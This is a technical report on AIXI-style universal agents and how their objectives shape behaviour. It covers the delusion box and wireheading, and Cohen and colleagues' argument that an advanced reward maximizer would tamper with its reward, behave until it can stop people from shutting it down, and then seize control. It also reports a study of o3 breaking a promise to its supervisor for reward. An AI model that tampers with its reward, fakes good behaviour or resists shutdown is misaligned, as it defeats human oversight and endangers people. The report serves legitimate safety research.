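# Reward-maximizing, knowledge-seeking and model-based-utility universal agents

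## The universal agent and where its objective enters

A universal agent is an idealized decision-maker that knows nothing in advance about the world it will act in. It treats every world that a computer program could generate as possible, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and plans optimally given those weights. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known universal agent, AIXI, in 2000. At every step, AIXI's input includes a number called the reward, and AIXI picks the actions with the largest expected sum of rewards. No computer can carry out the calculations that define AIXI, so it serves as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter co-authored, calls it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

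The reward is easy to replace with another objective. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, started from a design close to AIXI and made simple changes to two of its functions to get agents that seek goals, correct predictions or knowledge. This allows a controlled comparison in which we change the agent's objective, keep its expectations about the world the same, and see how much of its behaviour changes.

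### Histories and programs

At each time step, the agent sends an action $a$ to its environment and the environment returns an observation $o$, both from finite sets. The record so far, $h = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$, is the history, and $|h| = t$ is its length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends out, and whose observations are camera images and other sensor readings.

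Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) assumes that the latest observation and action hold everything relevant to what comes next. Universal agents don't assume this, so their choices can depend on the entire history. For example, a lever that a robot pulled on its first day may still matter a year later. Because each history is longer than the last, the agent is never in the same situation twice.

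An environment, in the simplest version, is a program $q$ that reads actions and writes observations. It is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the observations in it. The agent begins with a prior, a weight $\rho(q)$ for each program, and the probability of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q).$$

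AIXI uses one particular prior, the universal prior $\xi$, which gives a program of $|q|$ bits the weight

$$\xi(q) = 2^{-|q|}.$$

Each additional bit halves the weight. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and it has a picturesque reading that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out: feed a universal computer a program made of fair coin flips, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with the data at hand. Short programs are easier to hit by luck. Hutter presents the prior as a compromise between Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. (Some programs stop producing output, so the weights may sum to less than one. For now nothing hangs on that.)

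Learning then needs no separate mechanism. The probability of seeing $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is the share of the surviving weight that predicts it:

$$\rho(o \mid ha) = \frac{\rho(hao)}{\rho(h)}.$$

Suppose only three programs fit the history, one of 3 bits with weight 1/8 and two of 5 bits with weight 1/32 each. If the short program predicts that the next bit is 0 and both long ones predict 1, the agent gives 0 a probability of 2/3. In this setting, the agent updates only by deleting programs that predicted wrongly and rescaling the weights of the rest. If a 1 arrives, it deletes the short program and the other two rescale to 1/2 each.

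Random worlds need slightly more. One can treat a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, does, or one can let the hypotheses themselves be probability distributions $\nu$ with weights $w(\nu)$. Bayes' rule then reads

$$w(\nu \mid hao) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(o \mid ha)}{\xi(o \mid ha)}.$$

An observation that has low probability under $\nu$ lowers the weight of $\nu$ without removing it. The two descriptions give the same forecasts for AIXI, but they are not interchangeable for an agent whose objective depends on what it has learned, because in the second description, finding out which world the agent is in is different from finding out what the next random symbol will be.

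For pure prediction, where the agent takes no actions, Solomonoff proved a bound on total error. The error at each step of a binary sequence is the expected squared difference between the forecast of $\xi$ and the true probability. Summed over all steps, it is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the true distribution, up to an additive constant. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 350 however long the sequence runs, so the forecasts must become accurate.

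The prior does depend on the choice of universal computer, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Leike shows that some universal computers give AIXI a prior under which it behaves very badly. People often dismiss the choice because switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program (the length of an interpreter), but that bound does not rule out such priors. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free"; the universal computer is one parameter that remains.

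### The value recursion

The most convenient statement of the planning part comes from Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their general agent has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$, which says how much the utility at step $k$ counts for an agent deciding at step $t$. Three lines define its behaviour:

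$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\; v_t(ha)$$

Here $t = |h|+1$ is the step at which the agent is choosing, and it stays put while the recursion looks further ahead.

The recursion is easiest to read from the bottom. The value of a history is its own utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action available next. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, each weighted by the probability that the prior, updated on everything so far, gives to the observation. In the first line, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Written out in full, the recursion alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over observations, like a chess program's search with a probabilistic world in place of the opponent. It ends where the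 horizon function reaches zero, or converges if the weights shrink fast enough.

The probabilities inside the recursion depend on the imagined history, so the agent accounts for what it would have learned by that point. If trying an unfamiliar door would reveal something that improves later choices, the value of trying it already includes that improvement. The formula therefore needs no separate exploration bonus, although AIXI can still explore too little to find the best policy.

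To get AIXI, split each observation into a reward $r$ and everything else, and set the utility of a history to the last reward in it:

$$u(h) = r_{|h|}.$$

Let $w(t,k)$ be 1 for the present step and the next $m$ steps and 0 after that, and use $\xi$ for the prior. Hutter packs the same agent into one line. With $o_i$ standing for everything the agent receives at step $i$, reward included, the action at step $t$ is

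$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\Big)\,\xi(h_m).$$

Here $h_m$ is the history up to step $m$, made up of the real past followed by the imagined future, and $\xi(h_m)$ is the sum of the weights $2^{-|q|}$ of all programs $q$ consistent with that history. The objective is in the large brackets, $\xi$ is the prior, and the rest of the formula is the recursion.

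In Hutter's version, $m$ is a fixed final step, the end of the agent's life, whereas Ring and Orseau's window moves with the agent. With a moving window, a reward just beyond the edge counts for nothing at one step and in full at the next, so the agent may abandon a plan that it rightly thought best a step earlier. Leike avoids this by giving the reward at each step a weight that doesn't depend on the current time.

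### Three settings

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) writes the general agent as $\Pi(\rho, u, w, A, O)$, where $A$ and $O$ are the sets of actions and observations. AIXI is $\Pi(\xi, u, w, A, O)$ with reward as the utility. The prior $\rho$, the utility function $u$ and the horizon function $w$ are separate parameters, so one can change any of them without changing the others.

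The prior determines what the agent expects, and the horizon function determines how far ahead it looks. Hutter considers the horizon the only nontrivial choice left open in AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues note that no single way of trading near rewards against distant ones is optimal. Under the common geometric scheme, with each step weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so the agent is in effect always planning 44 steps ahead. Other schemes make it plan further ahead as it ages.

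The utility function $u$ defines the agent's objective. In *AIXIjs*, a website with working demonstrations of these agents, Aslanides calls the version with an arbitrary $u$ a "utility agent"; setting $u = r$ gives the ordinary reward learner. The input to $u$ is always a history, so the state of the world can affect the agent's utility only through what the agent has done and observed. Most of the problems with these agents stem from this limitation.

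The separation is not quite as clean as it looks in the notation. Some utility functions depend on the prior. For example, an agent that wants to be surprised uses $\rho$ to measure surprise, so changing the prior also changes its objective. The agents that Ring and Orseau compare also differ in their horizon functions as well as their utility functions. Their reward seeker counts all steps in its window equally, while their knowledge seeker counts only a single step in the distant future. A difference in their behaviour could in principle come from either the horizon function or the utility function.

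The separation also depends on the agent having a model of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that every earlier agent with an optimality proof in this general setting had one. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the sum of its future rewards directly, without modeling the environment. Because the objective is part of the quantity AIQI learns to predict, one could not change the objective later and keep what the agent had learned.

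### Informed and learning agents

A learning agent is hard to judge, since a poor choice may reflect ignorance or a strange objective. The usual remedy is to compare it with an informed agent, which already knows the true environment $\mu$. Formally, one replaces $\rho$ by $\mu$ in the second line of the recursion and nowhere else. Where the utility function itself mentions $\rho$, it keeps $\rho$. Ring and Orseau's informed prediction seeker, for instance, plans with full knowledge of the world but still has to make its predictions with the old prior. (Otherwise it would have nothing to get wrong.)

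Ring and Orseau expect their learning agents to approach the informed ones as experience accumulates. The established theorem for reward seekers is weaker. Leike proves that if an agent forecasts with a Bayesian mixture containing the true environment $\mu$, the gap between the value it expects from its own policy and that policy's true value in $\mu$ goes to zero. But the theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent may stay wrong forever about an action it gave up early, because it never collects the evidence that would correct it. So an argument about what the informed agent does applies to the learning agent only with a further argument about exploration.

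### An agent outside its world

Everything so far treats the agent as separate from the environment, sending it actions and receiving observations from it. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a program that plays chess but false for a robot, whose processor is a physical object that the robot or anyone else can physically alter. Ring and Orseau call the assumption strong and unrealistic.

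AIXI also faces a purely mathematical obstacle. It is incomputable and its prior covers only computable worlds, so no world in its prior contains AIXI. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, responded with a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. Genewein and colleagues also report a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues, in which an agent can reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

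The dualistic model rules out changes to the agent's code but allows interference with its inputs. A world in which some action replaces the next observation with a fake is an ordinary program, and AIXI's prior gives it weight like any other. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite observations before it receives them, therefore fits the standard framework without changes to the formulas.

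### Wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and, according to Hibbard, neglected to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines wireheading in artificial agents as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of pursuing what the reward is supposed to encourage. The definition extends naturally to any utility that depends on observations. In that case, a wireheading agent gets a high value by interfering with its observations instead of doing what they were meant to measure.

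Wireheading is narrower than gaming a badly chosen target. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward without hitting anything. It soon finds that driving in circles works very well. Its sensors measure its motion accurately, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that does wirehead. It earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it alters its own sensors so that they always register a win.

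Their notation separates the two numbers involved. A judge looks at the true state $s$ of the board and issues an inner reward $\check r$. What reaches the agent is the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

As long as nobody has tampered with the sensors, $d_s$ returns the number the judge issued. After tampering, it always returns 1. The agent receives only $r$. *AIXIjs* (2017), the paper on the demonstration software, represents the opportunity to tamper as a single tile in a grid. An agent that steps on it can set every later reward reading to the largest integer the programming language handles safely, around $10^{16}$.

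### A room with four actions

These general formulas are easier to compare in a small world where each agent's choice can be calculated. The following example, set in a room, is original to this report. The agent acts once, choosing one of four actions. Each observation consists of a display and a pay signal.

| Action | Effect on the room | Display | Pay signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | completes a job | blank | 0 or 1, with equal chance |
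| BOX | none | whatever the agent specifies | whatever the agent specifies |
| TEST | none | position of a hidden switch, up or down with equal chance | 0 |
| NOISE | none | one of 8 symbols, each with chance 1/8 | 0 |

WORK completes the job whether or not the pay signal is 1. BOX is a family of actions, one for each observation the agent could request, and it can imitate any observation the other three actions might produce, including a switch reading.

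The agent knows all of these odds but not the position of the switch, which was set before the agent arrived and does not move. Its prior gives weight one half to each of two possible rooms, one with the switch up and one with it down. The rooms differ only in the result of TEST. The pay signal from WORK and the symbol from NOISE are drawn afresh each time with the same odds in both rooms, so they carry no information about which room is real.

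With a one-step horizon, $w$ is 1 for the coming step and 0 afterwards, and the recursion shrinks to a single average:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,u(hao).$$

An agent chooses by computing this number for each action, taking the best version of BOX, and comparing the results. Every agent in the room has the same prior and horizon, so their choices can differ only because of $u$. There is no later step where knowing the switch's position could help, so any value TEST has for an agent must come from the utility function itself.

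## Reward, goal and prediction seekers that control their inputs

BOX, in the four-action room, is a small version of the delusion box that Ring and Orseau described in 2011. An agent in the real world will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. Ring and Orseau thought an intelligent agent would probably find a short-circuit there, a way to get high utility that its designers never intended. The delusion box represents all such short-circuits, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the agent's reward or hanging a picture in front of its camera.

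### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into two parts. One is the inner environment, which is the world as we would ordinarily think of it. It takes in an action $a^e_t$ and puts out an observation $o^e_t$. The other is the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent, applies a function $d_t$ to the observation and passes on the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

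At each step the agent takes an action $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program it writes for the box to run at that step and $a^e_t$ is an action for the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, which changes nothing, so the agent's observations are accurate until it picks a different program. If $d_t$ ignores its input and always outputs the same picture, the agent receives that picture whatever is happening outside.

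Because the two halves of the action are separate, the agent can falsify its observations and keep acting on the world in the same step. Using the box takes no time and uses up no resources. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so nothing in the world reacts when the agent changes it. (A real robot with tape over its camera would probably get a visit from an engineer.)

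The agent knows none of this at the start. To the agent, an action is a single symbol, and it must learn from experience that some actions determine what it observes next. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to a box existing, given its history so far.

### The reward maximizer

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and this agent can program the box to replace each reward with 1 without changing the rest of the observation. In Statement 1, Ring and Orseau compare the value of using the box with the value of not using it, and argue that the agent will use it this way.

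To keep the numbers simple, measure value as the average reward per step over the agent's planning window. (The reward maximizer counts every step in its window equally, so this makes no difference to its choices.) Suppose first that it uses the box. With probability $p$ the box exists, and the agent receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the agent receives at least 0. So

$$v(\text{box}) \;\ge\; p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 \;=\; p.$$

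Now suppose it leaves the box alone. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would earn honestly in a world that has a box. In a world without one, its honest reward is at most 1. So

$$v(\text{honest}) \;\le\; p\,\bar r + (1-p)\cdot 1 \;=\; 1 - p(1-\bar r).$$

The agent must prefer the box once the least that the box can be worth exceeds the most that honesty can be worth:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p &> 1 - p(1-\bar r)\\
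p + p(1-\bar r) &> 1\\
p\,(2-\bar r) &> 1\\
p &> \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.1, the agent uses the box once it is 53% confident that the box exists. The threshold rises to 67% at an honest average of 0.5 and 91% at 0.9. For an agent that already receives the maximum reward honestly, the threshold is 100%, since the box cannot increase its reward.

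These thresholds are deliberately cautious, because the derivation assumes that trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing and that honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box. Ring and Orseau therefore say that the agent uses the box *no later than* this point. Under more ordinary assumptions it would start sooner. If honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not a box exists, the agent compares $p$ with $\bar r$, and the threshold for an honest average of 0.5 drops from 67% to 50%. If the agent can also keep earning $\bar r$ with the other half of its action while it tries to program a nonexistent box, then trying the box has an expected reward of $p + (1-p)\bar r$. This is more than $\bar r$ whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so the agent would try the box for any $p$ above zero.

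A few trials can raise $p$ quickly. Suppose $p$ starts at 30%, and the agent takes the action that would set the reward to 1 if there were a box and receives a 1. If the same action yields a 1 one time in ten in worlds without a box, $p$ rises by Bayes' rule to $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1)$, or about 81%, which is already past the cautious threshold for an honest average of 0.5.

Hibbard points out that the argument works for any $\rho$, however the agent arrives at its probabilities, so it doesn't depend on AIXI's particular prior. Only a prior that gives no weight to worlds with a box would block it, and AIXI's prior gives them some. Better reasoning doesn't help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, and Ring and Orseau note that it would not keep the agent from using the box. The box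 really does raise the agent's utility, so a proof that it does would be correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier made the same point informally, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel. Ring and Orseau added a mechanism that made it possible to give agents with other objectives the same opportunity to control their inputs.

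Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximizer's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent doesn't lose its capacity to reason or take in information. It falsifies only its reward and observes everything else accurately, so it can still notice and respond to anything that threatens its use of the box.

### The goal seeker

The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal at most once. Whether it has reached the goal depends only on its observations:

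$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|}).$$

Its horizon function is $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves what the goal is worth.

Suppose the shortest string of observations that would satisfy $g$ from here has length $s$, and that the quickest honest plan takes $l$ actions. The honest plan can't be shorter than the string, because it has to produce satisfying observations too, at a rate of one per step. If the agent programs the box to output the string, it succeeds after $s$ steps provided the box exists. Otherwise it needs at least $l$ steps. Leaving out a constant factor common to both sides,

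$$v(\text{box}) \ge p\,2^{-s}, \qquad v(\text{honest}) \le 2^{-l},$$

and the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$p > 2^{\,s-l}.$$

This is the argument for Statement 2. Suppose a household robot's goal is to make tea, and three camera images of a full cup would satisfy $g$, while making the tea takes ten steps. The threshold is $2^{3-10} = 1/128$, or about 0.008. A robot that is 99% sure there is no box will still try to use one, because the remaining 1% is above the threshold.

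That is far below the reward maximizer's threshold, which never falls under one half in Ring and Orseau's derivation. The difference comes mostly from the horizon function. The goal seeker discounts so steeply that saving seven steps multiplies the value of success by 128. With the reward maximizer's flat window instead, an honest plan that is sure to work within the window would be worth at least as much as a faked success. The agent would then use the box only if $p$ exceeded the honest plan's chance of success. The two thresholds therefore don't show that pursuing a goal instead of reward makes an agent more inclined to use the box.

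The agent loses more information by faking a goal than by faking a reward, though. The reward maximizer has to overwrite only the reward, but $g$ depends on the observations themselves. The robot has to replace its camera images to fake a cup of tea, and it can't see the kitchen while it does so.

A utility function could also depend on the agent's actions, since a history records them along with its observations. In principle, it could give 0 to any history in which the agent programmed the box. But the designer would have to know beforehand which actions program the box, in a world the agent has yet to explore. Hibbard addresses this by computing utility from a model of the world that the agent learns from its actions and observations together.

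### The prediction seeker

The prediction seeker gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It always predicts the observation that is most probable under its prior, updated on the history. Predicting a complicated world usually requires learning how it works, but an agent that chooses its own observations can predict them without learning anything.

To see how much it saves, count its mistakes. Suppose that there are only two possible observations, 0 and 1, and that the true world is a program $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. The agent always predicts the observation that has more of the surviving weight behind it. Each mistake therefore deletes programs carrying at least half of that weight, and after $n$ mistakes at most $2^{-n}$ of the original weight is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight is still there:

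$$\rho(q) \le 2^{-n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le -\log_2 \rho(q).$$

With AIXI's prior, a world whose program takes 1,000 bits could cost the agent up to 1,000 mistakes.

Suppose the agent programs the box to output 0 at every step. Every world that contains a delusion box gives the same observations under this plan, so the agent doesn't need to find out which of those worlds it is in. The counting argument therefore applies to the whole set of box worlds, $Q_B$, and gives at most $-\log_2 \rho(Q_B)$ mistakes. This bound is lower than the bound for any single box world, because the set weighs more than any one of its members. If the box worlds together have a weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent makes at most 20 mistakes. After the last one, it learns nothing more about the world, because every observation is a 0 that it programmed the box to output.

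Statement 3 is that the prediction seeker will use the box. Ring and Orseau expect it to start doing so once worlds with a box hold more than half of the weight of all worlds still consistent with its observations. Like the goal seeker, it has to block its own view of the real environment to use the box this way.

A prediction-seeking agent might not even need a box to control its inputs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau describes an agent that jumps into a trap where all its observations are the same whatever it does, so its predictions are already perfect. He uses this example to distinguish prediction-seeking from knowledge-seeking. An agent can easily fake rewards, but it can't give itself new knowledge, because it already knows any information it could feed itself. That is why Ring and Orseau's fourth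 agent, which seeks knowledge, does not keep using the box.

### The three agents in the room

In the four-action room, the agent knows that BOX works, so $p = 1$. The goal seeker needs a goal it can observe, so we use the record of a paid job, which is a blank display with a pay signal of 1.

For the reward maximizer, WORK has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$, BOX has 1, and the other two actions have 0. The values are the same for the goal seeker, because WORK always leaves the display blank and produces the pay signal half the time. For the prediction seeker, the value of an action is the probability of its most likely observation. This is $\tfrac12$ for WORK, where the pay signal may or may not come, $\tfrac12$ for TEST, where the switch may be up or down, and $\tfrac18$ for NOISE, which has eight equally likely observations.

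| Agent | WORK | BOX | TEST | NOISE | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | BOX |
| Goal seeker | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | BOX |
| Prediction seeker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | BOX |

The reward maximizer, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker all choose BOX, so the job doesn't get done. A single request for a blank display and a pay signal of 1 would satisfy all three. If we remove BOX from the room, the reward maximizer and the goal seeker start working, while the prediction seeker has no preference between working and testing the switch.

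One might hope to fix the goal seeker by giving it a goal at which honest work always succeeds. Suppose the goal is just a blank display, which WORK guarantees. Then WORK and BOX tie at 1, and nothing in the utility function favours the honest option. (Ring and Orseau's agents break ties in dictionary order. On the names used here, that means BOX.)

### Statements and arguments

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and they say that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard describes the arguments as formally written but not complete proofs. The arguments are less complete for some agents than for others.

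The argument is nearly complete for an informed reward maximizer, which already knows that its world contains a box, because the box delivers the maximum reward at every step and no policy can do better. For a reward maximizer that is still learning, the result depends on $p$ rising past the threshold. The prediction seeker's argument is looser because it compares two upper limits on the number of mistakes. In a particular world, the number of mistakes the agent makes without the box may be well below its limit. If the inner environment just alternates between 0 and 1, for example, the agent will soon predict it perfectly, and the box will help it very little.

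The statements also assume that using the box is safe, meaning that nobody punishes the agent for it and nothing in the inner environment can damage the agent while it receives false observations. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption later in the paper, and the reward maximizer then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

But for a learning agent, the most important assumption is about $p$. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored its environment and that $p$ is as high as the argument needs. Hibbard likewise says that exploration can bring $p$ arbitrarily close to 1. Neither shows that the agent will explore that much, and Leike's results allow for a reward seeker that settles early into a high-reward routine and never discovers the box. The argument still needs a reason to expect that a capable reward maximizer will explore enough to find it.

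### Why a reward maximizer would test its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) offers such a reason. Its example begins with a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The display is always right, so the example sets aside every problem about defining what we want. We point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

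After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and at least two hypotheses about what determines them fit that record. Under the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display. Cohen calls this model distal because the display is far from the agent's own computation. Under the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera records. In Everitt and Hutter's notation from the previous section, the distal model is $r = \check r$ and the proximal model is $r = d_s(\check r)$.

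Ordinary experience can't decide between these models. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, each of them predicts every reward equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step and their ratio never moves:

$$\frac{w(\text{proximal} \mid h)}{w(\text{distal} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\text{proximal})}{w(\text{distal})}.$$

More observation alone would not reduce the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. To test them, it has to make the number the camera sees differ from the number on the display. In Cohen's example, the agent holds a sheet of paper marked 1 between the display and the camera while the display shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a next reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 and discards the distal model.

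Any experiment that separates the two models will favour the proximal one, because the agent receives the camera's number. The same holds if a person sends the reward to show satisfaction with something in the world. The agent may hypothesize that sending the reward is what satisfied the person, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

Suppose the operators try to teach the agent otherwise by covering the camera a few times during training, each time pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". The agent can amend the proximal model so that the reward is what the camera records except while someone is pressing the button. This model fits the new data perfectly, and it still gives the agent a reason to tamper whenever nobody is pressing the button.

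Whether the agent runs the test, and what it does afterwards, depends on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Its prior does not make the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
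4. Experiments that separate the two models cost it little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it the power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to work out within the first few rounds of each game what earns points. AIXI meets this assumption by construction, since it considers every computable explanation of its rewards. It also meets the assumption about planning, because its value recursion accounts for what it would learn from each action. Cohen has designed an advanced agent that doesn't plan this way, but expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

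How these assumptions work together is easiest to see with numbers. Say the agent gives the proximal model a probability $q$, expects $n$ more rewards, earns $\bar r$ per step honestly, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the proximal model is true. A test that costs it $c$ in lost reward is worth running when

$$q\,(1-\bar r)\,n > c.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the honest average is 0.5 and the test forfeits one full reward, then the test is worth running when the agent has more than 2,000 steps left. But if $q$ is one in a billion and only five rewards remain, the expected gain is a few billionths of a reward, and a rational agent won't run the test. Cohen gives this as a case where testing would make no sense.

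The assumption about the prior is the hardest to judge, and it fails for some agents. For example, a chess program that receives a reward for each win has the distal model "I get a reward when I win at chess". Its proximal model would have to include a planet, a computer on that planet, and a memory location that registers wins. For AIXI, 30 extra bits are enough to make a hypothesis a billion times less likely. Describing the planet would take vastly more than 30 extra bits, so the chess program would just play chess. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so its proximal model is only slightly more complex than its distal one. Cohen leaves open whether designers could use tricks like the button to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never gives it significant weight, and would like to see people try.

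### From testing to taking control

Under the first four assumptions, the agent believes its reward is whatever the camera records, but that doesn't yet make it misbehave. If it tapes a 1 over its camera while people are watching, it can expect them to switch it off, and it would then collect less reward over the long run. Its best plan is to behave until it can keep people from stopping it. Cohen therefore doubts that a moderately capable agent would seize its reward and do moderate harm. Ring and Orseau's agent never faces this problem, because nobody in its inner environment can intervene.

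The last two assumptions remove the restraint. If some action would secure the camera against all interference, and the agent is better at this contest than we are, taking control has the higher expected reward. The agent would also keep reducing even small risks. In Cohen's example, an agent that already expects maximal reward for the next million years, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, will still do whatever cuts that chance to one in ten million, such as building defences against comets. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent would compete with us for every joule of usable energy on Earth and leave none for our survival.

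The interviewers suggest that it would be easier for the agent to edit its own memory so that the cell holding the reward always contains a 1. Cohen agrees that the agent might act on this still more proximal model. But the edit alone wouldn't protect the memory cell from people who might restore it or turn off the computer the next day, so the agent would still have reason to stop them. Cohen also doubts that other AI systems would make good guards. If they are reward maximizers too, a stronger agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they have no reason to refuse.

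One way to break the argument is to change the agent's horizon and keep its utility function. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) do this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, and they accept that hijacking the reward is correct behaviour for a reward maximizer. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it cares only about rewards in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any steps left in it give a reward of 0. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it cares about, so it has no use for power outside the room. It still has an incentive to hijack the reward inside the room, and Cohen grants in the interview that such an agent might manipulate its operator into giving undeserved rewards.

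A short horizon also needs some physical enforcement. If a clock ends the episode after an hour, and the agent could break that clock within an hour and a half, it may have a reason to try. A short horizon also limits what the agent can be used for. In the March talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) says that the known solutions, including this one, seem unavoidably to make a system less capable.

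### Does training with reward produce a reward maximizer?

The agents above maximize reward by definition, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system with reward generally won't produce such an agent. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can was attending to trash at the time, so training reinforces its trash-handling and gives it no motive to press the reward button when it later learns that the button exists. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward but sees no evidence that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve. Cohen replies in the interview that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and can tamper with those observations whatever we call them. Turner has since become somewhat less confident,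 partly because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained models on invented documents about what their grader rewards, then looked for changes in behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So o3 became much more responsive during training to what it believed would earn reward, which is some evidence against Turner's prediction. But a model could respond this way without valuing reward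 for its own sake. As OpenAI notes, it might seek the grader's approval to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. The task also gave o3 no way to set the reward itself, so the results don't show whether it would use a delusion box.

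## Knowledge-seeking in deterministic worlds

The fourth agent that Ring and Orseau compare gets its utility from learning about its environment. Each observation deletes the programs that predicted something else, so the less weight survives, the more the agent has learned. Its utility is therefore minus the prior probability of its history, and its horizon function counts that utility at a single step, $m$ steps ahead:

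$$u(h) = -\rho(h), \qquad w(t,k) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k-t=m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It makes no difference to this agent how soon it finds something out, provided that it knows by the step that counts. (Ring and Orseau ask for utilities between 0 and 1, and this one lies between −1 and 0. Adding 1 to it would fix that without changing any of the agent's choices.)

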